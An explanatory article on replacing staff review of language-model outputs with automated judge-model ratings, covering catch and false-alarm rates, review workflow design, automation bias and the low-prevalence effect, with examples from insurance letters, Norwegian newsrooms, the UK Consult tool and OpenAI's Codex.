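# Replacing staff review of language-model outputs with automated ratings: how it works and what is lost

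## What staff review is and why organisations replace it

Many organisations use language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft text that other people will rely on, such as letters to customers, replies to patients and computer code. The models are sometimes wrong, and the wrong passages tend to read as fluently as the right ones. A common precaution is pre-release review, in which a member of staff checks a model's output before anyone outside receives it or relies on it. Some organisations now use a second piece of software instead, which rates each draft and releases the ones that pass.

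What a reviewer does depends on the kind of output. For example, when a model drafts a letter telling a customer that an insurer will pay only part of a claim, the reviewer compares the draft with the claim file. The reviewer checks that the sum and the appeal deadline are correct and that the clause the letter cites is in the customer's policy.

A patient might write to a clinic to ask whether to stop taking a blood thinner before having a tooth out. A model drafts a reply from the message and the medical record, and a nurse or doctor reads it, edits it and sends it. Much of the reviewer's work is noticing what the draft leaves out, such as another drug in the record that changes the answer.

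A model might propose a code change to a company's billing software. A programmer reads the changed lines and decides whether to merge them into the version that customers use. Automated tests will already have caught some mistakes, so the programmer mostly looks for mistakes that nobody thought to test for.

A reviewer who finds a fault can often fix it immediately. An automated rating is a score or a pass/fail verdict that software gives to an output. It only sorts the drafts, so someone still has to deal with the ones that fail.

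The timing of the check also matters. Only a check before release can keep a faulty letter from reaching the customer. If staff read the letter after release, the customer may already have acted on it, though the organisation can still send a correction. Reading released letters also lets the organisation estimate how often the model makes mistakes, and a random sample is often enough for that.

An organisation can instead release outputs on an automated rating alone, with no staff member reading those that pass before they go out. The rating often comes from a judge model, a language model that the organisation instructs to rate another model's outputs. Releasing outputs this way differs from releasing everything unchecked, although the two look alike to customers. Organisations can also combine automated rating with staff review, for instance by releasing letters based on a judge model's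 ratings and having staff read a few hundred of them the following week.

### An insurer's letters

A hypothetical insurer uses a language model to draft 10,000 letters a week, and 400 of them contain a serious error, such as a wrong payment or deadline. Staff who read every letter stop 65% of the faulty ones. A judge model reading the same letters stops 80% of the faulty ones, but it also stops 5% of the sound ones.

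The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that a check stops. Staff stop 260 of the 400 faulty letters each week, a catch rate of 65%. The other 140 are escaped errors, which are faulty outputs that pass every check and go out. If the judge model were the only check, its catch rate of 80% would leave 80 escaped errors a week.

The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that a check stops, and for the judge model it is 5%. This rate is easy to misread beside the catch rate because the two are percentages of different groups. The judge model stops 80% of the 400 faulty letters, or 320, and 5% of the 9,600 sound ones, or 480, so most of the letters it stops are sound. The example includes no false-alarm rate for staff.

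On these figures, the judge model looks like the better check if only escaped errors are counted. But the catch rates don't show whether the staff and the judge model miss the same letters, or whether one of them misses the errors that do the most damage. In the example, the number of faulty letters is given as 400, but a real insurer doesn't know that number. To work out either catch rate, someone has to find the errors that the check missed, which takes more careful reading than the weekly review ever gets.

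### Why organisations want to stop reading

The most obvious reason is volume. At two minutes a letter, the insurer needs about 333 hours of reading a week. That would occupy about nine people working 37.5 hours a week, with no breaks or other duties. Two minutes is also a short time to compare a letter with a claim file. Allowing one minute would halve the hours, but the catch rate would be unlikely to stay at 65%.

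Staff have more to review as more text is drafted, and drafting now takes little effort. A YouGov survey for Figma, a design software company, provides some evidence that output is rising. *A simple checklist for catching AI slop before it reaches your customers*, published by Dynamic Business in November 2026, reported that YouGov questioned 200 senior decision-makers and more than 1,000 professionals in Australia, at organisations that employ at least 20 people and actively use generative AI. Of the decision-makers, 78% said that output had increased since they adopted AI, and 59% said that fixing AI output had become one of the most time-consuming parts of their job.

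High volume causes delay, because a letter usually has to wait for a free reader before its two-minute check. If the insurer's staff can read 10,000 letters a week and the model starts drafting 11,000, the backlog grows by 1,000 every week. After four weeks 4,000 letters are waiting, and a new one joins a queue two working days long. The queue keeps growing until the insurer hires more readers or has them read less carefully. A two-day wait may be tolerable for a claims letter, but not for a reply to a patient who is having a tooth extracted the next day.

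Review also takes staff time. The professionals in the Figma survey said they spent a third of their working time creating or reviewing AI-generated material, but that figure doesn't separate the two. *The UK’s AI policies are stronger than its verification habits*, from the workplace AI software company Glean, separates them somewhat better. It reports that UK workers put 38% of their AI-related time into making the output usable and 36% into using AI to produce the work itself. The 38% still includes tasks other than review, such as supplying the model with missing context and rerunning prompts, and a judge model at the end of the process wouldn't remove those tasks.

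In a third survey, Censuswide questioned 1,000 business decision-makers, in sectors that included insurance and healthcare, for the AI company UnlikelyAI. Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster* reports that 99% of them spent at least some time each week checking AI output. For 18% this meant quick sense checks, while 20% redid some or all of the task by hand to verify it. Redoing a task in full uses up the time the model saved. Glean and UnlikelyAI both stand to gain from the view that ordinary AI output takes too much checking, so their exact percentages deserve some caution. But so many respondents report checking that it is hard to doubt the general finding that it takes up a noticeable part of the working week.

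A judge model, by contrast, reads a letter in seconds and costs far less than two minutes of wages. The saving is smaller than it first appears, because the organisation must also pay for building and testing the judge model and for handling the letters it stops. It can still be large for an organisation with thousands of similar outputs a week.

The last usual reason is inconsistency between reviewers. A letter might state the right payment but put the appeal deadline in the middle of a long paragraph near the end. One reviewer might stop it as misleading and another might approve it, so what the customer receives depends on who was on shift. Managers can reduce this inconsistency with a rubric, the written criteria by which a person or a judge model rates an output, but people apply a rubric differently when they are tired.

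A judge model gets the same rubric with every letter and doesn't tire. This advantage is limited, because the model can still give different verdicts on the same letter if the insurer runs it twice. Its consistent verdicts may also be wrong, since a model that misreads a policy rule will misread it in every letter where the rule applies. Nine reviewers are unlikely to share one misreading, and a reviewer who spots it can tell the others.

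Staff also miss errors, 35% of them in the insurer's case, which makes all four reasons for replacing staff review more persuasive. The 333 hours a week might seem worth paying for if careful reading caught nearly every error.

### How common unchecked and machine-checked output is

In the Figma survey, 27% of professionals and 28% of senior decision-makers said that their organisation passes AI-generated work on to customers and colleagues before anyone has checked it. If YouGov's samples behave like random ones, sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way for the professionals and about 6 for the decision-makers, so the two groups' results are effectively the same.

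The respondents were describing their organisation's habits as they saw them, and nobody compared their answers with records. Sharing unchecked work could mean every customer email or one careless slide deck, and an internal memo counts the same as a quote to a client. So the survey doesn't show that 27% of AI output goes out unread. Figma also had a stake in the result. Its country manager for Australia, Alex Train, used the findings to argue for "human craft and accountability", which suits a company whose customers are designers.

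In the survey, 89% of the professionals agreed that human judgement is the essential foundation of customer trust, and 27% said their organisation shares unchecked work. At least 16% must therefore have said both. Lack of time seems a likelier explanation for the unchecked work than lack of conviction, though the survey doesn't settle it.

Smaller and older surveys point the same way. *UK marketers fail to check AI outputs, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports a Reading Room survey of 75 senior marketing leaders at UK organisations with revenue above £30 million. Only 27% always reviewed AI output before using it, 12% rarely or almost never did, and the remaining 61% did some of the time. These shares are rough because the sample is small, with 27% being about 20 people and 12% about 9. In a snapshot of Australian employees from the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), 57% had relied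 on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy, and 59% had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

These numbers can be consistent with the UnlikelyAI survey, in which 99% of decision-makers check AI output every week. A manager who checks two drafts on Monday and forwards ten unread on Tuesday would count in both statistics. Most of these surveys measure whether people ever check, or ever fail to, but an insurer deciding whether to keep its reviewers would want to know what share of outputs somebody reads.

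Machine-checking is harder to count. The most direct evidence is a survey of UK business leaders conducted and published by GWI, a market-research company. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reported in November that some of these leaders use one AI to check the facts in another's output, although they know that AI makes mistakes. Of the leaders surveyed, 81% used AI as an everyday tool, and 56% had relied on AI for a major decision and later learned that what it told them was wrong or misleading. The consequences they reported included customer complaints (35%) and financial losses (26%).

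These are self-reports too, and the 56% can only include errors that somebody discovered. GWI's respondents may also be keener on AI than most British firms. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that around 35% of UK businesses with 10 or more employees were using at least one AI technology in June 2026, as were 49% of those with 250 or more. The 81% describes leaders rather than businesses, so it doesn't contradict the ONS figures, but it is not the share of British companies that run on AI.

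The cross-checking that Woollacott describes may also differ from the arrangement in the insurer example. A director might paste a market forecast into a second chatbot and ask whether it looks right. This check has no fixed rubric or measured catch rate, and the director decides what to do with the answer. In the insurer example, the judge model would decide which letters go out. Employee surveys are a poor way to find out how often models make such decisions, because the staff who would have to report it never see the letters. A reliable count would have to come from the logs of the systems that release the letters.

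## How a review workflow is built

An organisation can put several checks between a model's draft and the person who receives it. The least expensive checks usually come first, so that staff don't spend time on drafts that software could have stopped. The insurer could put each letter through these six steps, though a smaller organisation might manage with two or three.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
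|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks | The draft and the records it should match | Pass or fail on each rule |
| Automated rating | The draft, the rubric and ideally the claim file | A score or verdict, sometimes with a reason |
| Member of staff | The draft, the claim file and perhaps the verdict | An approved, edited or rejected letter |
| Second reader | The original draft, or the version the first reader approved | A second verdict, which may differ from the first |
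| Release decision | The results of the earlier steps | A letter that goes out, waits or returns for redrafting |
| Record | Every version, verdict and edit | Data for measuring errors later |

### The checks in order

Fixed checks are rules that ordinary software applies the same way every time. The insurer's software could confirm that each letter states a payment and an appeal deadline, that the payment matches the claim file, and that the clause it cites exists in the customer's policy. Such checks cost almost nothing to run and are very reliable within their rules, but they miss anything that nobody wrote a rule for. A lookup can confirm that clause 14 exists, but not that it justifies refusing the claim. The checks also depend on accurate records. If the claim file contains the wrong sum, the software will pass every letter that repeats it.

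The judge model can check things that are hard to write as fixed rules, such as whether clause 14 supports the refusal. The errors it can catch depend on the material it receives. If it receives only the letter, it can assess whether the wording is clear but not whether the sum is right.

A workflow can also send a rejected draft back to the first model for another attempt. This saves staff time but can weaken the check. Suppose that each redraft keeps the original error and that the judge model has an 80% chance of catching it on each attempt, regardless of earlier results. The faulty letter then has a 20% chance of getting through within one attempt, 36% within two and 49% within three. The real figures should be lower, because redrafting will often fix the error and a judge model that caught it once will probably catch it again. Still, it makes sense to limit the number of attempts and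 then pass the letter to a person, a step known as escalation.

Staff can correct a letter as well as stop it, but they can also add a mistake, such as a mistyped sum. Fixed checks that run only on the model's draft won't catch this, so the checks should run again after every edit. The earlier steps also make errors rarer in the letters staff read. The insurer's judge model would pass 9,200 letters a week, of which 80 are faulty. Staff reading those letters would encounter an error about once in 115 letters, compared with once in 25 if they read everything. It is hard to keep looking carefully for something so rare, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it independently, makes it harder.

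Without the judge model, staff let 140 faulty letters through each week. A second reader who caught 65% of those would bring the number down to 49. That estimate is probably optimistic, because faults that the first reader missed are likely to be harder to spot than average, and each reader may be less careful knowing that the other is there. Giving the second reader the original draft, without the first reader's edits, makes the two verdicts more independent, but someone then has to settle the disagreements.

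The workflow needs a rule for combining the results into a release decision, including what to do when a step produces no result. If the judge model goes offline on a Friday afternoon, the software could hold every letter until Monday or release them all unrated. Managers should choose between these options in advance.

The record should contain the original draft, the verdicts, the edits and the time each reader spent. If the system stores only the letter that went out, nobody can tell later how often staff changed anything or what kinds of mistake the model made. A full record also makes it easier to interpret an audit sample, a set of released outputs that the organisation picks at random for a person to read. Records can mislead, since a click on "approve" doesn't prove that anyone read the letter.

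### Who checks

A reviewer who did the underlying work can usually check a draft much faster than someone who didn't. A claims handler who settled a claim already knows what payment the draft letter should state, while a colleague has to open the file and work it out. But the colleague is more likely to notice a mistake in the settlement itself. If the handler misread the policy, the letter will repeat the misreading and the handler will probably approve it.

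Some evidence on how much staff time each arrangement takes comes from Norwegian newspapers. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) asked the national newspaper VG, the regional daily Bergens Tidende and the small local paper Fjell-Ljom how much human checking they need. None of them had measured how long checking takes, so the times are staff estimates. Trattner, a professor at the University of Bergen who directs a research centre on media technology, declares ties to all three. Bergens Tidende and Schibsted Media, which owns both that paper and VG, help fund the centre, and Trattner is preparing a grant application with Fjell-Ljom.

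VG publishes roughly 200 new articles a day, and a model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each. A second model checks these suggestions before a journalist sees them. Across all the newsrooms using the system, it rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts in October 2026. The journalist then checks what remains, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. The rejection rate doesn't measure how often the second model is right, since a model can reject good work. Most of the letters that the insurer's judge model stops, for instance, are sound.

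Reporters at Bergens Tidende write 15 to 20 stories a day themselves, because the paper doesn't currently permit AI to write them. A model then produces a short version of each finished story, which the reporter is responsible for checking before an editor looks at it. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimated that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and the editor's another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand would take the reporter three to five minutes. For 20 stories a day, reporters would spend at most about 40 minutes checking instead of 60 to 100 minutes writing. If the estimates are right, this saves time, but not much for a whole newsroom.

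The development editor guesses that about one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because its grammar is clumsy or it misses what the reporter thinks is the main point. Invented facts almost never appear. The newspaper knows of no critical mistake it has published this way, although some may have gone unnoticed.

Office workers report a much heavier burden. Trattner cites a Workday survey of 3,200 employees who use AI at large companies, in which rework took up nearly 40% of the time that AI had saved. In a survey by researchers at BetterUp and Stanford, 1,150 US employees said that each piece of "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't, took nearly two hours to deal with. Trattner attributes the heavier burden to office reviewers often being new to the material and having to work out the correct answer before they can judge the draft.

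This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Trattner acknowledges that the surveys rely on self-reports and concern longer documents. A summary of a finished article is also unusually easy to check, because everything it should contain is in the article. Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted, told Trattner that invented facts are "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content generally. The difference may be due to the narrow task or to the well-informed checker, and Trattner can't tell which. Having reporters check summaries of one another's stories would help distinguish the two explanations.

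These newsrooms also don't represent all of Norwegian journalism. Håvard Wannebo, an AI mentor for local newspapers, describes seeing serious cases of misuse in *KI-mentorene har rundet 60 redaksjoner* (Silvola, 2026), and the mentors often found that their job was to slow newsrooms down. Wannebo also believes that local newsrooms know the least about AI guidelines (Silvola, 2026, *Opplever ofte at ingen i redaksjonen vet*). Even VG makes an exception to its usual practice for VGX, an app in which AI agents write the items. According to the newsletter News Machines, the app runs around the clock with no editors on shift to read new items as they appear. Some of its material may have had a human check earlier, because the app groups incoming articles and videos.

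People still do the final check on VG's ordinary articles and Bergens Tidende's summaries, and at Bergens Tidende they also still do the reporting and writing. After testing AI on hundreds of stories, Fjell-Ljom's editors concluded that a good model is not enough and that the newsroom has to control the workflow around it, as Vold (2026) argues in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*.

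### What the reviewer sees and how long they have

To judge whether a draft is correct rather than just plausible, a reviewer needs to see the sources, such as the claim file. Showing the reviewer the judge model's verdict may save time by pointing to the likely problem, but it may also make the reviewer more likely to agree with it.

The UK government's Consult tool shows how the design of a review workflow can affect a measurement. A government team called the Incubator for AI built Consult to analyse public consultations, some of which draw more than 100,000 responses. The tool first generates a list of themes for each question, such as "cost" or "safety", and officials edit the list. A language model then assigns themes to each response. In the evaluations, a reviewer saw the response with the tool's themes already ticked, changed any ticks that looked wrong and saved the result.

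Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) found in *Consult Evaluation* that reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of responses to a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. In a later, larger test for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation about disability benefits, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). When a response had a single reviewer, that reviewer left the tool's themes unchanged 73% of the time. Two people independently reviewed each response in a separate set, and the agreement rate, the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict, was 65%.

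The Incubator for AI concluded that the tool was at least as good as a human process because reviewers agreed with it more than with each other. But both reviewers in each pair had started from the tool's themes. If two people independently leave those themes unchanged on 73% of responses, they will both do so on only 53% of them. Some of their edits will also match, raising their agreement above 53%. So two people correcting the same draft can easily end up closer to the draft than to each other, even if the draft isn't very good. The two agreement rates also come from different phases of the test, between which policy experts gave more feedback on the themes. A better comparison would have some reviewers assign themes without seeing the tool's answer.

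The insurer could take a similar precaution in its daily work by having reviewers record their own verdict on a letter before they see the judge model's. This takes longer than showing them the letter and the model's verdict together, so the insurer might do it for only a few hundred letters a week.

The same evaluations give some of the best available figures on review time, because the software logged when each response first appeared on a reviewer's screen. The median review time was 23 seconds per response in the Scottish test and 19 seconds in the DWP one. Longer responses took longer. In the Scottish test, responses reviewed in under five seconds averaged 12 words, and those that took more than a minute averaged 138. Makinson and colleagues inferred that reviewers took the time they needed for difficult answers. The figures show that reviewers weren't clicking through at a constant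 speed, but not that 23 seconds was enough to notice a missing theme.

A time limit should depend on what the reviewer has to look up. Nineteen seconds may be plenty for ticking themes beside a short comment, but the insurer's reviewer could barely open the claim file in that time and would end up judging the letter on how it reads.

### What the reviewer may do

The simplest thing a reviewer can do is edit the letter, but that helps only the customer who receives it. If the model has put the same wrong appeal deadline in 300 other letters, those remain wrong. Rejecting the letter alerts whoever runs the model to the problem, provided that the reviewer gives a reason and somebody reads it.

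A reviewer may also need the power to halt the release of all similar letters until someone finds the cause. A false alarm could delay thousands of sound letters, and a manager under pressure to clear the queue may discourage halting. The insurer could limit the delay by letting a reviewer stop one type of letter for an hour while a second person looks at a few examples.

In the Scottish test, reviewers could correct how the tool sorted individual responses but couldn't change the list of themes, which officials had approved before the sorting began. When a response didn't fit any theme, reviewers could only label it "Other". They used that label 793 times, while the tool used it 47 times. Some of the reviewers' "Other" labels reflected mistakes or a need for somewhere to put negative comments, but others marked themes that were missing from the list. The tool was poor at noticing these gaps.

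The officials who approved the list told Makinson and colleagues that the work was tiring and that they feared getting the themes wrong, since they couldn't edit them later. They were first shown three example responses for each theme, and the team raised the number to ten after they asked for more. After checking the results, the officials thought they should have changed the tool's original themes less. Sorting a small sample of responses before sign-off, as the evaluation suggests, would let officials see how a theme is applied while they can still change it.

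### What people keep when they stop reading every output

Reviewers in the Scottish test wanted to check fewer responses, but didn't want to give up human checks entirely. In May 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced a similar plan in *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*. Major consultations would soon use Consult without officials reading every response, but officials would always review the themes and use a searchable dashboard to look at how the tool had sorted the responses.

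The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales, worked roughly this way. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. They did this by comparing the tool's work with human work on a sample of responses (Independent Water Commission, 2025). Policy experts individually read the long submissions that water companies, regulators and charities had sent in their own formats.

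The government also reported that the tool agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favors the tool, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one particular group.

Officials kept control of the list of themes in the DWP consultation. The UK's *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* describes how they added, split and combined themes, and sometimes kept a less common theme that they thought important. They could also search the individual responses behind each total. This division of labour suits a consultation because officials mostly use the overall ranking of themes, which a few wrongly sorted comments rarely change. The insurer has less room for error because each customer acts on one letter.

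Adoption has been slower than the 2025 announcement suggested. In September 2026, the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* described Consult as still being tested on a small number of live consultations, with a wider roll-out planned for 2027.

A software team at OpenAI made human review optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a five-month experiment in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote every line of an internal product. The code grew to about a million lines through roughly 1,500 proposed changes, while the team directing the work grew from three engineers to seven. For each change, Codex reviews its own code, asks other agents to review it and revises it until they all approve. Codex often then merges the change without human review.

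Errors can slip through this loop at several points, but the team doesn't rely on the agents' verdicts alone. Fixed checks enforce rules on dependencies between parts of the program, file size and naming. When a check fails, the error message includes instructions for fixing the problem. The agent can also run the program, reproduce a reported bug and record videos from before and after the fix, so a person who wants to review the change can see, without reading the code, whether the fix worked. For complex work, the team stores the plan and a log of decisions next to the code.

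The release rule is deliberately loose. Few checks can block a merge, and when a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it later instead of holding the change. Lopopolo justifies this by saying that, for this team, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", and adds that the same rule would be irresponsible where output is low. How easily a team can undo a mistake seems at least as important as how much it produces. The OpenAI team can replace a faulty line of code the same afternoon, and most of the people affected are colleagues. The insurer produces plenty of letters, but if a faulty one causes someone to miss an appeal deadline, a corrected letter the next month can't undo the harm.

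The looser arrangement also caused problems for OpenAI. Codex copied poor patterns that were already in the code, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up. They later wrote their preferences down as rules and set agents to search regularly for violations. People can review most of the resulting repairs in under a minute. Lopopolo gives no count of the errors that reached users, and says the team doesn't yet know whether the code will stay coherent over several years. OpenAI also sells Codex, so it had a reason to publish a success.

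The engineers still decide what to build, turn users' complaints into requirements and check whether the product does what they wanted. When Codex gets stuck, they work out which tool or instruction it lacks. Their review comments become new documentation or fixed checks, so an objection to one change can apply to every later one, as long as someone still reads enough of the code to object.

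## How many errors staff catch

To improve on staff review, an automated rating only has to catch more errors than the staff do. The insurer's staff let 140 of the 400 faulty letters through each week. Few organisations know their own staff's catch rate, but researchers can measure it by giving reviewers drafts with known errors and counting how many errors they fix.

### Experiments with known errors

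In 2025 Biro and colleagues published an experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in which 20 primary-care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulated exercise. Four of the drafts contained significant errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One had a typo in a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

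In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians caught about a third of the four faulty drafts on average, roughly half the rate of the insurer's staff. Only one corrected all four, and each error got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians. Between 35% and 45% of them sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% left each error in, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and still missed the error. An organisation that treats edits as a sign of careful review would have overrated these physicians' reviews. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

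The experiment was small, and because no real patient could come to harm, the physicians may have read less carefully than usual. They all worked from drafts, so the results can't show how many mistakes they would have made in replies they wrote themselves.

Clinicians seem choosier in practice. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that use was low in live trials and that clinicians nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it. But the New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never got a response, so low use doesn't mean that staff were spotting errors. Discarding a draft removes its errors but also loses any time it might have saved.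 Correcting a draft takes time too, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details add to physicians' editing time.

People checking computer code did slightly better than the physicians. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python six short tasks each to complete with a coding agent. Most rated themselves intermediate programmers, and the researchers didn't require professional experience. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal, though the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results.

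In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a defect, they had gone beyond the required tests, but often in a way that couldn't have exposed the problem. For example, one program was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the example in the instructions wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, and in five of those they looked at it but didn't recognise what it meant.

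Participants also rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 tasks in which they left the defect in. The insurer therefore probably can't find missed errors by asking reviewers which letters they felt unsure about.

The 39% is an average over very different defects. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task. The insurer's 65% would also depend on the mix of errors. If the drafting model stopped making the obvious mistakes, that figure could fall without any change in the staff.

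In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings that cited fabricated sources. The number has grown each year even though courts have punished some of the people responsible, so the threat of a penalty hasn't been enough to make everyone look up the cases they cite. These filings don't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many false citations lawyers removed before filing. Some of the filers also had no lawyer.

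### Why reviewers miss errors

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) explains that automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a false statement from the software or overlook a problem the software didn't flag. The insurer's reviewer might approve a wrong deadline because it is stated plainly in the draft, or might not open the policy because the judge model flagged nothing.

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested how much errors in AI advice affect physicians who know that AI makes mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using and evaluating AI, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate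 errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group whose recommendations had no deliberate errors.

The trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. Either way, the physicians didn't make up the difference despite 20 hours of training. Their task was to reach a diagnosis, which takes more independent thought than approving a finished letter.

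Automated comments can also draw attention to the wrong things. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who saw a language model's reviews found more minor problems in the code but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. If the judge model comments on a letter's tone, the insurer's reviewer may fix the tone and miss that the payment is wrong.

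People don't favour AI text in every way. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* also describes German experiments in which evaluators preferred thesis texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-written. But someone can dislike a draft's style and still accept its facts.

Fluent writing makes errors harder to notice. Clumsy sentences in a hurried letter may warn the reader to check the facts too, but a language model's mistakes come without that warning. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes court filings that have real citations and confident language but arguments that no lawyer seems to have thought through. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had a similar problem with legal research tools, which often cited real cases that didn't support the stated principle. Confirming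 that a case exists can make such a passage look more reliable than it is. The insurer's fixed checks could have the same effect, since a reviewer may take a valid clause number as a sign that somebody checked the reasoning.

Time pressure matters as well, though its effect is hard to measure. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing. In the experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't, but some of that difference is the time they spent on the repair. Giving the insurer's staff four minutes a letter instead of two would help only if they spent the extra time reading the claim file.

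### When faults are rare

People also miss a larger share of errors when there are fewer to find. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in artificial X-ray images of luggage. The miss rate was four times as high when 1% of the images contained a target as when 50% did. Later researchers found the same effect in radiologists and airport security officers.

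People also seem more likely to miss kinds of target that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on players of a game who had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. The insurer's reviewers might become good at catching wrong deadlines, which they see every day, but miss the rare letter addressed to the wrong person.

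Adding reviewers doesn't always reduce the number of missed errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51% of those cells, despite knowing the 10% rate in advance. Majority votes by seven students missed even more.

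If each of three reviewers independently catches a fault with probability *p*, a majority of them catches it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). At the insurer's catch rate of 65%, a majority catches 72% of faults. At 49%, it catches 48.5%, so voting makes the result slightly worse. The insurer may not reach 72%, because its reviewers may tend to miss the same faults. Chen and Howe note that in one of Wolfe's later experiments, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

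Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people who rarely see a target get used to answering "no" and press the button too quickly. When people could correct their answers, they missed far fewer targets. This explanation seems to hold for easy searches, but according to Chen and Howe, neither a chance to correct the answer nor a longer search solved the problem in harder ones.

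A newer explanation for why people miss rare targets is that they get bored and their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked them whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in how often people missed rare and common targets.

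These percentages don't apply directly to the insurer, because checking a letter against a claim file is a different task from looking for a shape in a picture. The general effect probably does apply, since reading hundreds of sound letters in a row is also boring. Biro's team suspected that the physicians had become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. But 22% of those drafts were faulty, compared with 4% of the insurer's letters, so office reviewers may do worse than the experiments suggest, unless the real consequences of their work keep them alert.

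### Ways to catch more

The best-supported remedy is to mix known errors into the work and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. Many countries require something similar at airports. The screening software adds a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and immediately tells a screener who spots it that it was a test.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students who searched for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary searches. Adding 50 test searches, each containing a T and followed by feedback, helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary searches, with no noticeable increase in false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, people improved mainly on the kind that appeared more often in the tests. So putting wrong sums in the insurer's letters as tests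 would do little to help staff catch wrong deadlines.

Other results are less encouraging. Chen and Howe compared two readers per image with one reader who also saw many test images, for about the same total work. In their more realistic experiment, which used shapes resembling tumours, the single readers found more targets but also raised more false alarms. They were more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Epping and colleagues found the same trade-off among 290 people who labelled blood cells on a commercial app. When half of the test images showed cancer instead of a fifth, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but wrongly flagged more healthy ones. The trade-off could be worthwhile for the insurer, because rechecking a sound letter takes a few minutes, while a customer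 can lose a claim over a missed appeal deadline.

The greater obstacle is the number of test letters needed. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, the tests raised the share of searches with a target from 10% to 25%. To raise its share of faulty letters from 4% to 25%, the insurer would have to add about 2,800 faulty letters a week, which would take another 93 hours to read. The extra alertness may also fade quickly. Participants in the coding experiment fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The 11 cases involved six people, so this is weak evidence.

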